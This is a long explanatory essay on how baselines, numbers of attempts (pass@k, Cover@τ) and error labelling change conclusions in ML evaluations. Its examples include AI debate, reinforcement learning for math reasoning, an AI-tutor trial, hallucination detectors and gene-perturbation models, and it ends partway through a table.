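Most of debate's 9-point lead over ordinary consultancy comes from hearing both sides. Debate beat the version in which neither side sees the other's case by only 2 points, and debates with a single round, where nobody could reply, were just as accurate as those with two. This fits poorly with the original case for debate, which was that each side would expose the other's errors.

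In the same experiments, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 points as Arnesen and colleagues trained the debaters to win, but training consultants to persuade brought no such improvement. Having an opponent may therefore matter more during training than when the judge reads the arguments.

None of these comparisons holds the amount of computing constant. Kenton and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues that came close to doing so for a related use of debate, in which models argue to improve their own answers. On reasoning tasks, debate was no better than asking for the same number of separate answers and taking the most common one.

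### Reinforcement learning and undertested baselines

A researcher may choose the right baseline and still test it badly. This seems to have happened often in early work on reinforcement learning for mathematics, which trains a language model by rewarding it when a checker accepts its answer to a problem.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested many of these models and the models they started from. They used the same software and hardware throughout, chose the best sampling settings for each model, and averaged over ten runs on the smallest benchmarks. AIME'24, one of these benchmarks, has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points.

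Several methods started from a small version of DeepSeek-R1 that had already learned from a larger model's worked solutions. The reported gains for one of them, Open-RS, were 10 to 15%. In the retest, the starting model scored 28.7% on AIME'24 and the three Open-RS models scored between 28.9% and 31.3%, which was not a significant improvement. Only DeepScaleR improved robustly on the starting model across benchmarks. It scored 37.0% on AIME'24 and 30.3% on the following year's exam, where the starting model scored 22.3%.

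Gains were larger for methods that started from base models, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. The results for one such model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, also show why it matters which version serves as the baseline:

| Model | MATH500 | AIME'24 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.3% | 20.7% | 29.0% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9% | 22.7% | 39.3% |
| LIMR | 76.5% | 30.7% | 39.3% |
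| Oat-Zero | 79.4% | 28.0% | 43.8% |
| Instruction-tuned model | 82.9% | 15.7% | 41.3% |

The middle three rows are models trained with reinforcement learning, and all three beat the base model on every benchmark in the table. But anyone choosing a model could instead download the instruction-tuned version from Qwen's developers, which beats all three on MATH500. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning is generally superior. That is too sweeping for this model, since all three reinforcement learning models beat the instruction-tuned version on AIME'24, and Oat-Zero also beats it on OlympiadBench. The results cover small open models from early 2025 and a single attempt at each question, so they do not settle how useful reinforcement learning is in general.

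Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in seven popular papers with scores that Qwen's developers and Hochlehnert's team had reported for the same models. In most of the papers, the score before training was well below the score reported elsewhere. In several, even the score after training was lower than the better-measured baseline.

One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, drew attention for reporting that even random rewards greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It reported that the model scored about 49% on MATH500 before training, but the model scored 64.3% in the retest. The last column below shows the gains recalculated from the higher baseline.

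| What the training rewarded | Reported gain | Implied final score | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 77.8% | 13.5 |
| Answers matching incorrect labels | 24.6 | 73.6% | 9.3 |
| Random answers | 21.4 | 70.4% | 6.1 |
| Answers in the right format | 16.4 | 65.4% | 1.1 |

Random rewards produce 74% of the gain from correct rewards when measured against the lower baseline, but only 45% against the higher one. Rewarding the format alone produces almost no gain over the higher baseline.

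Chandak and colleagues argue that untuned base models lose marks for reasons that have little to do with mathematics. A base model may solve a problem but state the answer in a form the answer checker doesn't recognise, or reach its output limit before stating it. If a model solves 65% of the problems but presents only three-quarters of its correct answers properly, it scores about 49%. Training that only fixed the presentation would raise its score by 16 points. A better prompt, a few worked examples or a more flexible answer checker might do the same with almost no effort.

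Giving every model the same prompt can still favour one side of a comparison. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models do best with the chat format they were trained on, but note that base models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better without it. They therefore recommend tuning the settings for each model separately.

The recalculated gains in the table assume that better testing would not also raise the trained models' scores, which may be wrong. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, a reader pointed out that better testing might add 15 points to the trained models too, in which case the original gains would stand. Chandak and colleagues agreed that all the models should go through the same tests, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers' authors had not released the trained models. The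 evidence therefore shows that the reported gains are unreliable, not that they are false. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) later linked the conflicting conclusions about reinforcement learning to how well a model already suits the task.

### One part of a larger programme

A randomised trial with a sound baseline can still reveal little about the part of a method that people care about. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested the online learning platform Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, together in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. For two years, some grades used both in their daily remedial mathematics sessions, while the others continued with their usual mix of teaching and software, without an AI tutor.

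Attendance was 94% in both groups, so the trial compares two ways of spending the same time. Being assigned to the programme raised achievement by about 0.06 standard deviations per school year across both years, and by about 0.08 in the second year. This result is useful to a school that already runs such sessions, since the licence costs only about $15 per student per year. It doesn't show whether the AI tutor helps, because no group used the platform without the tutor.

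To judge the AI tutor's contribution, Oreopoulos and Low compared their results with a separate study of Khan Academy without AI. That study estimated an average gain of 0.0047 standard deviations per hour of practice, and 0.0086 in classrooms where students mastered skills efficiently. Oreopoulos and Low's estimate of 0.0072 is between the two, and they conclude that the gains with the tutor resemble those from the platform alone.

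The resemblance is weak evidence that the tutor added nothing. The standard error of 0.0040 gives a 95% interval from about zero to 0.015, so the true figure could be three times the average without AI. The two studies also covered different students and used different methods. Records of how students used the tutor are more informative. The median student sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Students consulted the tutor so rarely that it probably contributed little, but it might do more for students who used it.

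In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the organisation's founder, chose to "anchor on" the larger figure of 0.14 standard deviations, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. It comes from the same comparison as the second-year effect of 0.08. Many students left the remedial sessions as they improved, and dividing 0.08 by the share still taking part, about 60%, gives 0.14. The larger figure is more relevant to a parent whose child will attend all year and the smaller one to a district deciding whether to adopt the programme, but neither is an estimate of what the AI tutor adds.

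### Baselines inside a metric

Some metrics include a baseline. One example is the deletion test, which researchers use to compare methods of explaining a model's predictions. Each explanation ranks the model's inputs by importance. The tester deletes the top-ranked inputs and measures how far the prediction falls, and the explanation that causes the larger fall scores better. But most models can't run with an input missing, so the tester replaces the deleted inputs with substitute values, called the reference input.

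Suppose a model values a house at £2,000 per square metre plus £50,000 per bathroom. A house with 100 square metres and three bathrooms is then worth £350,000. An explanation that measures contributions from zero ranks floor area first, because it contributes £200,000 and the bathrooms contribute £150,000. An explanation that compares the house with the area's average, which is 95 square metres and one bathroom, ranks bathrooms first, because the two extra bathrooms add £100,000 and the extra floor area adds £10,000.

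| Reference input | Fall after deleting floor area | Fall after deleting bathrooms | Winning explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | £200,000 | £150,000 | Floor area first |
| Average house | £10,000 | £100,000 | Bathrooms first |

In a weighted sum like this one, replacing an input x with a reference r lowers the prediction by w(x − r), where w is the input's weight. Floor area contributes the most to the price when the reference is zero, but the bathrooms explain why this house costs more than a typical one. A buyer is more likely to want the comparison with a typical house, and a house with no floor area is not a sensible reference.

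Many explanation methods also measure importance relative to a reference input. If the tester uses the same reference as one of the methods, that method has an advantage that may disappear with a different reference.

With images, a tester might paint the deleted pixels black. If the model recognises a black cat by its fur, deleting the fur barely changes the model's output, so an explanation that correctly highlights the fur scores poorly. Painting the pixels grey would reveal the fur's importance but could hide the importance of a grey background. Large patches of either colour also produce pictures unlike any the model saw in training, so part of the fall in its output may come from the unfamiliar picture rather than the missing pixels.

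## One attempt or many

A language model can answer the same problem differently each time, so its score also depends on how many attempts it gets. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The pass@k of a benchmark is the average over its problems, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

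Evaluators don't know p, so they collect n attempts at each problem, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. Using c/n in place of p gives estimates that are too low on average when k is above 1. The usual estimator, which Mark Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021 for models that write code, avoids this bias:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct answer. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no correct answer, so the estimate of pass@5 is 0.78. The simple formula with p = 0.2 gives 0.67. When k equals n, there is only one group, so a problem scores 1 if any attempt is correct, even by luck, and 0 otherwise.

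Pass@k favors breadth because a problem counts as solved if any of the k attempts succeeds. With 100 attempts, raising the chance of success per attempt from 0 to 5% adds 0.99 to a problem's expected score, while raising it from 50% to 100% adds almost nothing. With one attempt, the second improvement adds ten times as much as the first.

Allowing more attempts per problem can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A solves half the problems with probability 0.9 and never solves the rest, while model B solves every problem with probability 0.2. With one attempt per problem, A solves 45% of the problems on average and B solves 20%. With ten independent attempts, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, A solves about 50% and B about 89%.

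| Attempts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.495 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.4995 | 0.488 |
| 4 | 0.49995 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

A is more than twice as accurate as B with one attempt and still slightly ahead with three, but B leads from four attempts onwards. A can never score above 0.50, however many attempts it gets.

### Does reinforcement learning widen a model's reach?

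Crossings like this one started a dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches language models to solve new problems. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion on six benchmarks. They also tested models that write code and models that solve problems with diagrams. The largest k was usually 128 or 1,024, depending on the benchmark.

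The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models they started from generally caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach but narrows the range of problems it can solve. But a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions clearly beat its base model at every number of attempts.

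They also tracked a 7-billion-parameter model during training with GRPO, a popular algorithm that compares each attempt at a problem with other attempts at it. The scores are percentages.

| | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
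| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Longer training improved single-attempt accuracy but reduced pass@256. By the end of training, pass@256 on Omni-MATH had fallen by 5.2 points, or about 43 of the 821 test problems. Scores on MATH500 are too close to the maximum to show much.

Yue and colleagues' own results contradict their claim that base models consistently win at large k. After 150 training steps, all six algorithms they tried, including GRPO, beat the base model at 256 attempts on MATH500. Three also beat it on Omni-MATH, though by at most 0.6 points. Some of the trained models' gain on a single attempt may come from better formatting, which hardly matters when one good answer in 256 is enough.

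### Lucky answers

If a problem has a short answer, a model may guess it by chance after enough attempts. The table shows pass@k for a model that picks at random from a fixed set of possible answers.

| Possible answers | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 128 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 3% | 42% | 99% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 12% | 64% |

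*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example using a set of probability problems whose test answers take only 30 different values. A 7-billion-parameter model without reinforcement learning reached a pass@k of 1 within 8,192 attempts. Guessing favours models whose answers vary, because a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer gains nothing from further attempts.

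Wen, Liu and colleagues argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) that lucky answers explain why base models catch up. Their metric, CoT-pass@k, counts an attempt only if the final answer and the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) are both correct. It uses the same estimator, but c is the number of attempts that meet both conditions.

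One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. Another AI model checked each piece of reasoning several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as usual. On CoT-pass@k, the trained model led at every k up to 1,024 on the American competition exams AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 exam is the better test because it appeared after the base model's training data ended. Training made little difference on MATH500 and AMC23, an easier competition, and didn't help on Minerva.

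Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the answer could improve the reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and the rest use flawed reasoning. Sound attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time, and flawed ones 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. Sound attempts average 0.48 more than this and flawed ones 0.12 less, so GRPO makes sound reasoning more likely. The argument covers the problems used in training and doesn't guarantee improvement on new ones.

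Luck probably doesn't explain the whole result, though. Yue and colleagues took the hardest school mathematics problems that each model had solved and read the solutions that reached the correct answer. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. The base model also overtook the trained one in code, where guessing almost never works because an answer must pass a set of tests.

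These hand checks cover few problems, while Wen and colleagues' much larger check depends on an AI judge. If that judge tends to reject sound but badly written reasoning, it will underrate the base model. Lucky answers may well explain much of the crossing on AIME, but they can't explain the crossings in code.

### Other models and tasks

Whether the curves cross also depends on the model and the task. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained two Qwen2.5 models on 92,000 examples from six fields, including mathematics, code and logic. On AIME 2024, the curves for the 7-billion-parameter model and its base model crossed at k = 64. The 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model throughout.

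Model size alone can't explain this. Yue and colleagues tested a different trained version of the same 32-billion-parameter base model on the same exam, and the base model did overtake it. The two studies used different training data and different sampling settings, which control how varied a model's answers are. Cheng and colleagues found that settings that allow more variety raised their trained models' pass@k at large k. Yue and colleagues also raised the variety of a trained model's output, to match the base model's, but the base model still scored higher at large k.

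On logic puzzles that ask who lives in which house, both models that Cheng and colleagues trained could solve more puzzles than their base models when given many attempts. Such puzzles are probably rare in the text that base models learn from, so there was more left to learn. But the training data included puzzles of the same kind, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of logic.

Tests of AI agents can limit the number of steps in each attempt as well as the number of attempts. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) propose pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each allows up to T rounds of interaction, such as searches. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent may need one search for the director's name and a second for that person's nationality. In that case, extra attempts with one search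 each don't make up for the lack of a second search.

A 7-billion-parameter model was tested on 100 questions of this kind, with up to five rounds per attempt. With one attempt, it scored 36.3% before reinforcement learning and 33.5% afterwards. The two versions scored the same at about four attempts, and at 64 the trained model led by 81% to 77%. Training helped only when the model had several attempts, which is the opposite of the usual pattern in mathematics. Neither version gained much from more than two rounds, so the training did not work by teaching the model to search for longer.

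Zhai and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that the training gave the agent new capabilities. The trained and original agents differed on six questions, of which the trained agent solved five and the original solved one. If training had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Failing a question 64 times also doesn't show that an agent can't solve it, because an agent with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 64 attempts 53% of the time.

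The comparison with imitation learning is more convincing. A model trained to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 training problems reached 73%. The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitation model missed, and the imitation model solved one that the agent missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

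### Reliability as well as reach

Dragoi and colleagues propose measuring how reliably a model solves problems with Cover@τ, the share of problems it solves on at least a fraction τ of its attempts. In the example of models A and B, Cover@0.2 is 50% for A and 100% for B, while Cover@0.5 is 50% for A and zero for B.

Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ.

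At k = 1, every value of τ has the same weight. At k = 16, 97% of the weight is on values below 0.2, so the score depends almost entirely on whether the model ever succeeds.

Cover@τ is the fraction of problems that a model solves with a success rate of at least τ. If one model's Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every τ, its pass@k is also at least as high at every k. The reverse isn't true. Suppose model A solves every problem half the time, while model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. They have the same pass@1, and A has a higher pass@k at every larger k. But at τ = 0.8, A's Cover@τ is 0% and B's is 50%.

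Dragoi and colleagues found a similar contrast on probability problems unlike those used in training. The starting model easily beat the trained ones at large k. It covered many problems when τ was below 0.01, but its coverage had fallen sharply by τ = 0.025. Across five kinds of mathematics problem, it solved 1.1% of problems at least 80% of the time, compared with 12% to 23% for the trained models.

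The choice of τ can change which training method looks best. On a set of integration problems at τ = 0.2, GRPO scored 66.0%, ahead of the 62.0% scored by KL-Cov, a method designed to keep a model's answers varied. At τ = 0.8, KL-Cov scored 56.3% and GRPO scored 48.7%.

### Problems gained and lost

A single coverage figure doesn't show which problems a model can solve. If training lets a model solve ten new problems but makes it unable to solve ten others, pass@k at the largest k stays the same. Yue and colleagues list the AIME 2024 problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved at least once. The base model solved 23 of the 30, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, four were solved only before training and one only after.

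Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Flat-RLVR*, made the same comparison in October 2026 with 256 attempts per problem. They report percentages for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters trained with GRPO, which correspond to these counts:

| Benchmark | Problems | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 500 | 3 | 9 |
| AMC23 | 40 | 3 | 2 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 3 | 0 |
| AIME 2026 | 30 | 2 | 3 |
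| All problems | 630 | 13 | 17 |
| Average of the five percentages | | 6.3% | 5.4% |

Kim and colleagues use the averages in the last row and describe a net loss of coverage. Counting every problem once gives a net gain of four problems. The sign changes because the average gives each benchmark equal weight, so one AIME problem counts about 17 times as much as one from MATH500.

Neither result is reliable, because the table comes from a single training run. Over three runs, average coverage after training was 64.8% (± 3.7 points), compared with 64.0% for the base model. The direction is clearer for a small Llama model, where GRPO gained 50 problems and lost 20.

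Kim and colleagues designed Flat-GRPO to stop training from suppressing rare correct solutions. On the Qwen model, it gained 17 problems that the base model could not solve, the same number as GRPO, but lost only nine that the base model could. It therefore solved more problems in total than GRPO only because it lost fewer.

Some gains and losses would appear even without training. A model with a 1 in 256 chance of solving a problem will solve it at least once in 63% of batches of 256 attempts, so if the same model ran two batches, there is a 46% chance that one would include a solution and the other would not. An evaluator can measure how often this happens by comparing two batches from the base model before comparing the base model with the trained one.

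All six studies tested open models with at most 32 billion parameters, mainly or entirely from the 2024 Qwen2.5 family. Reinforcement learning often narrowed the range of mathematics problems these models could solve, especially when training was long, but sometimes widened it. The results are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

### Choosing the number of attempts

Pass@1 suits a user who asks once and can't easily check the answer. A larger k makes sense when a reliable checker can pick out the correct attempt, as with software tests or formal proofs. In that case, k should be the number of attempts the user has the resources to run, and a fair comparison should include the resources those attempts use.

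Without a checker, pass@k overstates what the user will get. Suppose model B gives the right answer to a problem 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. Its pass@16 is 0.97, but the most common of its 16 answers will usually be wrong.

For a researcher planning further training, a useful k is the number of attempts the model makes at each problem during training, because the model can learn only from successes that occur. Yue and colleagues used eight attempts in their training runs. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has only about an 8% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts.

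A system that runs unattended must succeed every time, which pass@k doesn't measure. The chance that all k attempts succeed is p^k. Averaged over the problems, the chance of ten successes in a row is 17% for model A and about one in ten million for model B, even though B's pass@16 is almost twice A's.

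## Which errors the score counts

A metric defines which outputs count as errors and how much each error matters. Researchers who agree on the baseline can still disagree about either choice.

### Who decides which answers are wrong

Language models sometimes give fluent but false answers, known as hallucinations. A hallucination detector scores each answer by how likely it is to be false. Researchers usually judge the detector by its AUROC, the chance that a random false answer scores higher than a random true one. To calculate it, they need to know which answers are false, and checking thousands of answers by hand is slow.

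Many researchers use word overlap instead. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that an answer and a reference answer share in the same order. Precision is the length of this series divided by the number of words in the answer, recall is the length divided by the number of words in the reference, and ROUGE-L is the F1 of the two. A common rule is to label an answer false if its ROUGE-L score is below 0.3.

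This rule penalises long answers. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", precision is 1/6 and recall is 1. F1 is then 0.29, so the rule labels a correct answer false.

Labelling mistakes can make a useless detector look good. Suppose a model gives 50 short answers and 50 long ones, and half of each are false. With correct labels, a detector that flags long answers has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. If the labelling rule marks every false answer as false but also marks the 25 correct long answers as false, the detector's AUROC rises to 0.83.

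*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares labels from ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, with labels from GPT-4o-mini, a language model that judged whether each answer was correct. Three people also assessed 200 of the answers. Both methods caught 95.7% of the answers that the people considered wrong. But the people agreed with only 40% of ROUGE-L's "wrong" labels, compared with 74% of GPT-4o-mini's. Both methods would probably do better on typical answers, because the sample concentrates on answers where the two disagreed.

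The table gives the AUROC of six detectors on one model's answers to questions that people typed into Google. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, and semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question repeatedly.

| Detector | Word-overlap labels | Model judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
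| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Semantic entropy moves from fourth place to first. Perplexity is 0.134 better than length-normalised entropy under the first set of labels and 0.061 worse under the second.

*The Illusion of Progress* gives the fall in perplexity's score, the largest in the study, as 45.9%. That is the drop of 0.268 divided by the new score; dividing by the old score gives 31%. Neither percentage accounts for the 0.5 that a random detector scores. Perplexity's lead over that baseline fell by 76%, from 0.352 to 0.084.

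Some scores rose, such as perplexity's, which went from 0.715 to 0.725 on a second model's answers, averaged over three sets of questions. On the same answers, eRank's score fell from 0.765 to 0.638, moving it from first place to fourth.

Simple measures of answer length, such as its average and how much it varies, matched or beat semantic entropy and other complex detectors. Length may carry real information, since a model may ramble on questions it can't answer, but word-overlap labels exaggerate its value. Adding five example answers to the prompt makes a model's answers more uniform, and doing so cut eRank's fall on the second model from 0.127 to 0.029. This suggests that answer format caused much of the disagreement between the labels.

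The judge's labels are better than those from word overlap, but about a quarter of the answers it marked wrong in the human check were right. Its mistakes would also inflate the score of any detector that makes the same ones.

### Do deep models predict how cells respond?

In cell biology, researchers can agree on the size of every error and still reach opposite conclusions about a model, because they disagree about which errors matter.

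A cell's expression profile records how active each of its thousands of genes is. Biologists can turn a gene up or down, which they call a perturbation, and measure how the other genes respond. Nobody could test every combination of genes in every kind of cell, so researchers train models to predict the results. Some of these are foundation models, which they first train on data from millions of cells and then adapt to a particular task.

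Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep learning models. In the first test, the models had to predict the effect of turning up two genes at once. Their training data included the effect of each gene alone and the effects of 62 other pairs. The baseline simply added the two separate effects:

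prediction = profile with gene A + profile with gene B − untreated profile.

The error was the square root of the summed squared differences between predicted and measured values for the 1,000 most active genes. On 62 new pairs, all seven models had substantially larger errors than the baseline. The researchers got the same overall result with a correlation instead of an error, and with other sets of genes.

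Adding the separate effects of two genes can't predict interactions, where the joint effect differs from that sum. The deep models were also poor at finding interactions, and none did better than a baseline that always predicts no change from untreated cells. This baseline has some success because the joint effect is smaller than the sum in more than half of the interactions in the data.

The second test covered genes that were not perturbed in the training data. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues left out two of the seven models because they did not suit the task or the data. The simplest baseline, the mean predictor, gives the average profile across the training perturbations for every new gene. None of the deep models consistently beat it or a simple linear model. Only a linear model first trained on perturbations in another dataset consistently beat all the other approaches.

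The study covers only four datasets, all from cancer cells. The researchers mostly used each model's default settings and asked the developers to check their code, so mistakes in running the models are less likely to explain the result.

### Why the average response scores well

*Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) attributes the mean predictor's success partly to the fact that most perturbations noticeably change only a small share of genes.

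Suppose a perturbation raises 10 of 1,000 genes 1 unit above their averages in perturbed cells and leaves the rest at their averages. Each gene's measured value includes a random error with a variance of 0.04, and a repeat of the experiment would have independent errors with the same variance. The table gives the expected squared error per gene for three predictions.

| Prediction | All 1,000 genes | The 10 genes that moved |
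|---|---|---|
| Mean predictor | 0.05 | 1.04 |
| Repeat of the experiment | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Every gene up by 1 unit | 1.03 | 0.04 |

The mean predictor misses every change specific to the perturbation, but this adds only 10 × 1² / 1,000 = 0.01 to its error over all genes. The repeat experiment captures all 10 changes, but its own random errors add 0.04. The mean predictor therefore scores better than the repeat over all genes, even though its error on the 10 genes that changed is 13 times as large.

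Mejia and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They randomly split the cells given each perturbation into two halves and used one half to predict the other. In a dataset with 32 cells in each half, this prediction had the highest plain squared error of any they compared, although it was the only one based on measurements of the perturbation being predicted.

The second property is a shift that many perturbations share. Studies often score the predicted change from untreated cells by its correlation with the measured change. Write s for the part of each gene's change that all perturbations share and d for the part specific to one perturbation. The true change is s + d, and the mean predictor gives s. If s and d are uncorrelated across genes, with standard deviations σₛ and σ_d, the correlation between the prediction and the truth is

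r = σₛ / √(σₛ² + σ_d²).

If the shared part has twice the standard deviation of the specific part, the mean predictor gets a correlation of 0.89 even though it makes the same prediction whichever gene was perturbed. Measuring changes from the average of all perturbed cells removes the shared part, so the mean predictor then predicts no change in any gene.

Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025) found this problem independently in *Systema*. When they scored changes from untreated cells, the mean predictor had a higher correlation than three deep models on all ten datasets. Part of the shared shift was biological. In one dataset, 46% of perturbed cells but only 25% of untreated ones were in the first phase of the cell cycle. The researchers attribute this difference to chromosome damage that stops cells from dividing. A model that predicts this shift captures a real effect, but it may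 not capture what each gene does. When they removed the shared shift, the effects of new perturbations remained hard to predict, though some models partly recovered the effects of groups of related genes.

### Weighting the genes that move

Mejia and colleagues propose a weighted error for each perturbation:

weighted error = Σ w × (predicted activity − measured activity)²,

where the sum runs over all genes and the weights w add up to 1. They set the weights in four steps:

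1. Compare each gene's activity in the cells with this perturbation and in all other perturbed cells, using a t-statistic (roughly, the difference divided by its standard error).
2. Drop the minus signs and rescale the results so that the smallest is 0 and the largest is 1.
3. Square them, which increases the contrast.
4. Divide each by the total.

If three genes have t-statistics of 1, −3 and 11, the rescaled values are 0, 0.2 and 1. Their squares are 0, 0.04 and 1, and the weights are 0, 0.04 and 0.96, so the third gene almost entirely determines the score. Comparing with other perturbed cells instead of untreated ones keeps the shared shift from influencing the weights.

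They also propose a weighted R² on which the mean predictor can't score above zero. Let Δ be a gene's true change from the average of all perturbed cells. The mean predictor's weighted error is Σ wΔ², which is at least as large as the weighted variance of the changes, Σ wΔ² − (Σ wΔ)². R² is 1 minus the ratio of the error to the variance, so the mean predictor's R² is at most zero.

The researchers then used the weighted error to train GEARS, one of the seven models that had lost to simple baselines. On pairs of genes, this raised its median weighted R² from −0.068 to 0.555. A model trained on a metric will do better on that metric, so they also measured an unweighted correlation, which improved too. This check is only partly independent, because it covers the genes that distinguish each perturbation from the others. *Needles in the Haystack*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that such training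 improved several families of models on independent metrics.

GEARS did not clearly beat the mean predictor on genes that were not perturbed in the training data, and the new training helped less on these genes. GEARS clearly beat the mean predictor when the test covered only the 5% of perturbations that affected the most genes.

### Testing a metric without testing a model

The mean predictor can serve as a negative control, a predictor known to be uninformative about the question. Using half of the cells to predict the other half can serve as a positive control, a predictor known to be near the best possible. If a metric gives the negative control the better score, it is a poor test of whether a model has learned the effects of particular genes.

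In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller, Mejia and colleagues (2025) used controls to test 13 metrics on 14 datasets. They used a quantity called the dynamic range fraction to measure how well each metric separates its controls. A simple way to express such a separation is to divide the gap between the two controls' scores by the gap between the negative control's score and a perfect score.

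In the example with 1,000 genes, squared error over all genes gives (0.05 − 0.08) / 0.05 = −0.6, which is negative because the controls are in the wrong order. Squared error over the 10 genes that moved gives (1.04 − 0.08) / 1.04 = 0.92, so the controls are far apart and leave a wide range for measuring what a model has learned.

Miller and colleagues found that plain squared error and correlations of changes from untreated cells often separated the controls poorly, while weighted and rank-based metrics separated them consistently. On the metrics that separated the controls well, deep models beat the mean predictor, the untreated profile and linear baselines, but they beat the sum of two separate effects only in some cases.

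*AmbiModBench* (2026) uses a finer test, which mixes the average response with a real replicate in different proportions:

mixture = (1 − a) × average + a × replicate.

A metric suited to finding specific effects should improve as a, the weight on the real measurement, rises from 0 to 1. In the 1,000-gene example, the expected squared error over all genes is 0.01(1 − a)² + 0.04a² + 0.04. This is lowest at a = 0.2, so giving the real measurement more weight than that makes the score worse. On the 10 genes that moved, the best value of a is 0.96. The plain squared error measures what it should in both cases, because a prediction close to the average does minimise the total squared error when most genes barely move.

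The benchmark also shuffles the replicate's values among the genes. If a metric ignores which gene each value belongs to, the shuffled replicate gets the same score as the original, so the metric can't show whether a model predicted changes in the right genes.

Controls can also show that a metric is saturated. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a related task, predicting how a new cell type or species responds to a known treatment. One of its nine metrics is the AUROC of a classifier that separates predicted cells from real ones. Lower is better, but every method scored close to 1. Even artificial cells built from the true share of zeros and the true distribution of each gene's activity scored 0.944.

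Sun and colleagues' own method, which uses no neural network, did significantly better than a standard deep model on eight of the nine metrics. One of the eight is this saturated metric, where a significant difference has little practical meaning.

### Two weightings of the same drug predictions

Bisht and Agarwal found that a linear model's rank in a contest depended on the weights used to score it. The contest's official weights, which used the weighting that Mejia and colleagues had proposed, differ from drug to drug. Bisht and Agarwal's substitute gave each gene the same weight for every drug. The table shows the weighted errors, with ranks in brackets.

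| Model | Stand-in weights | Official weights |
|---|---|---|
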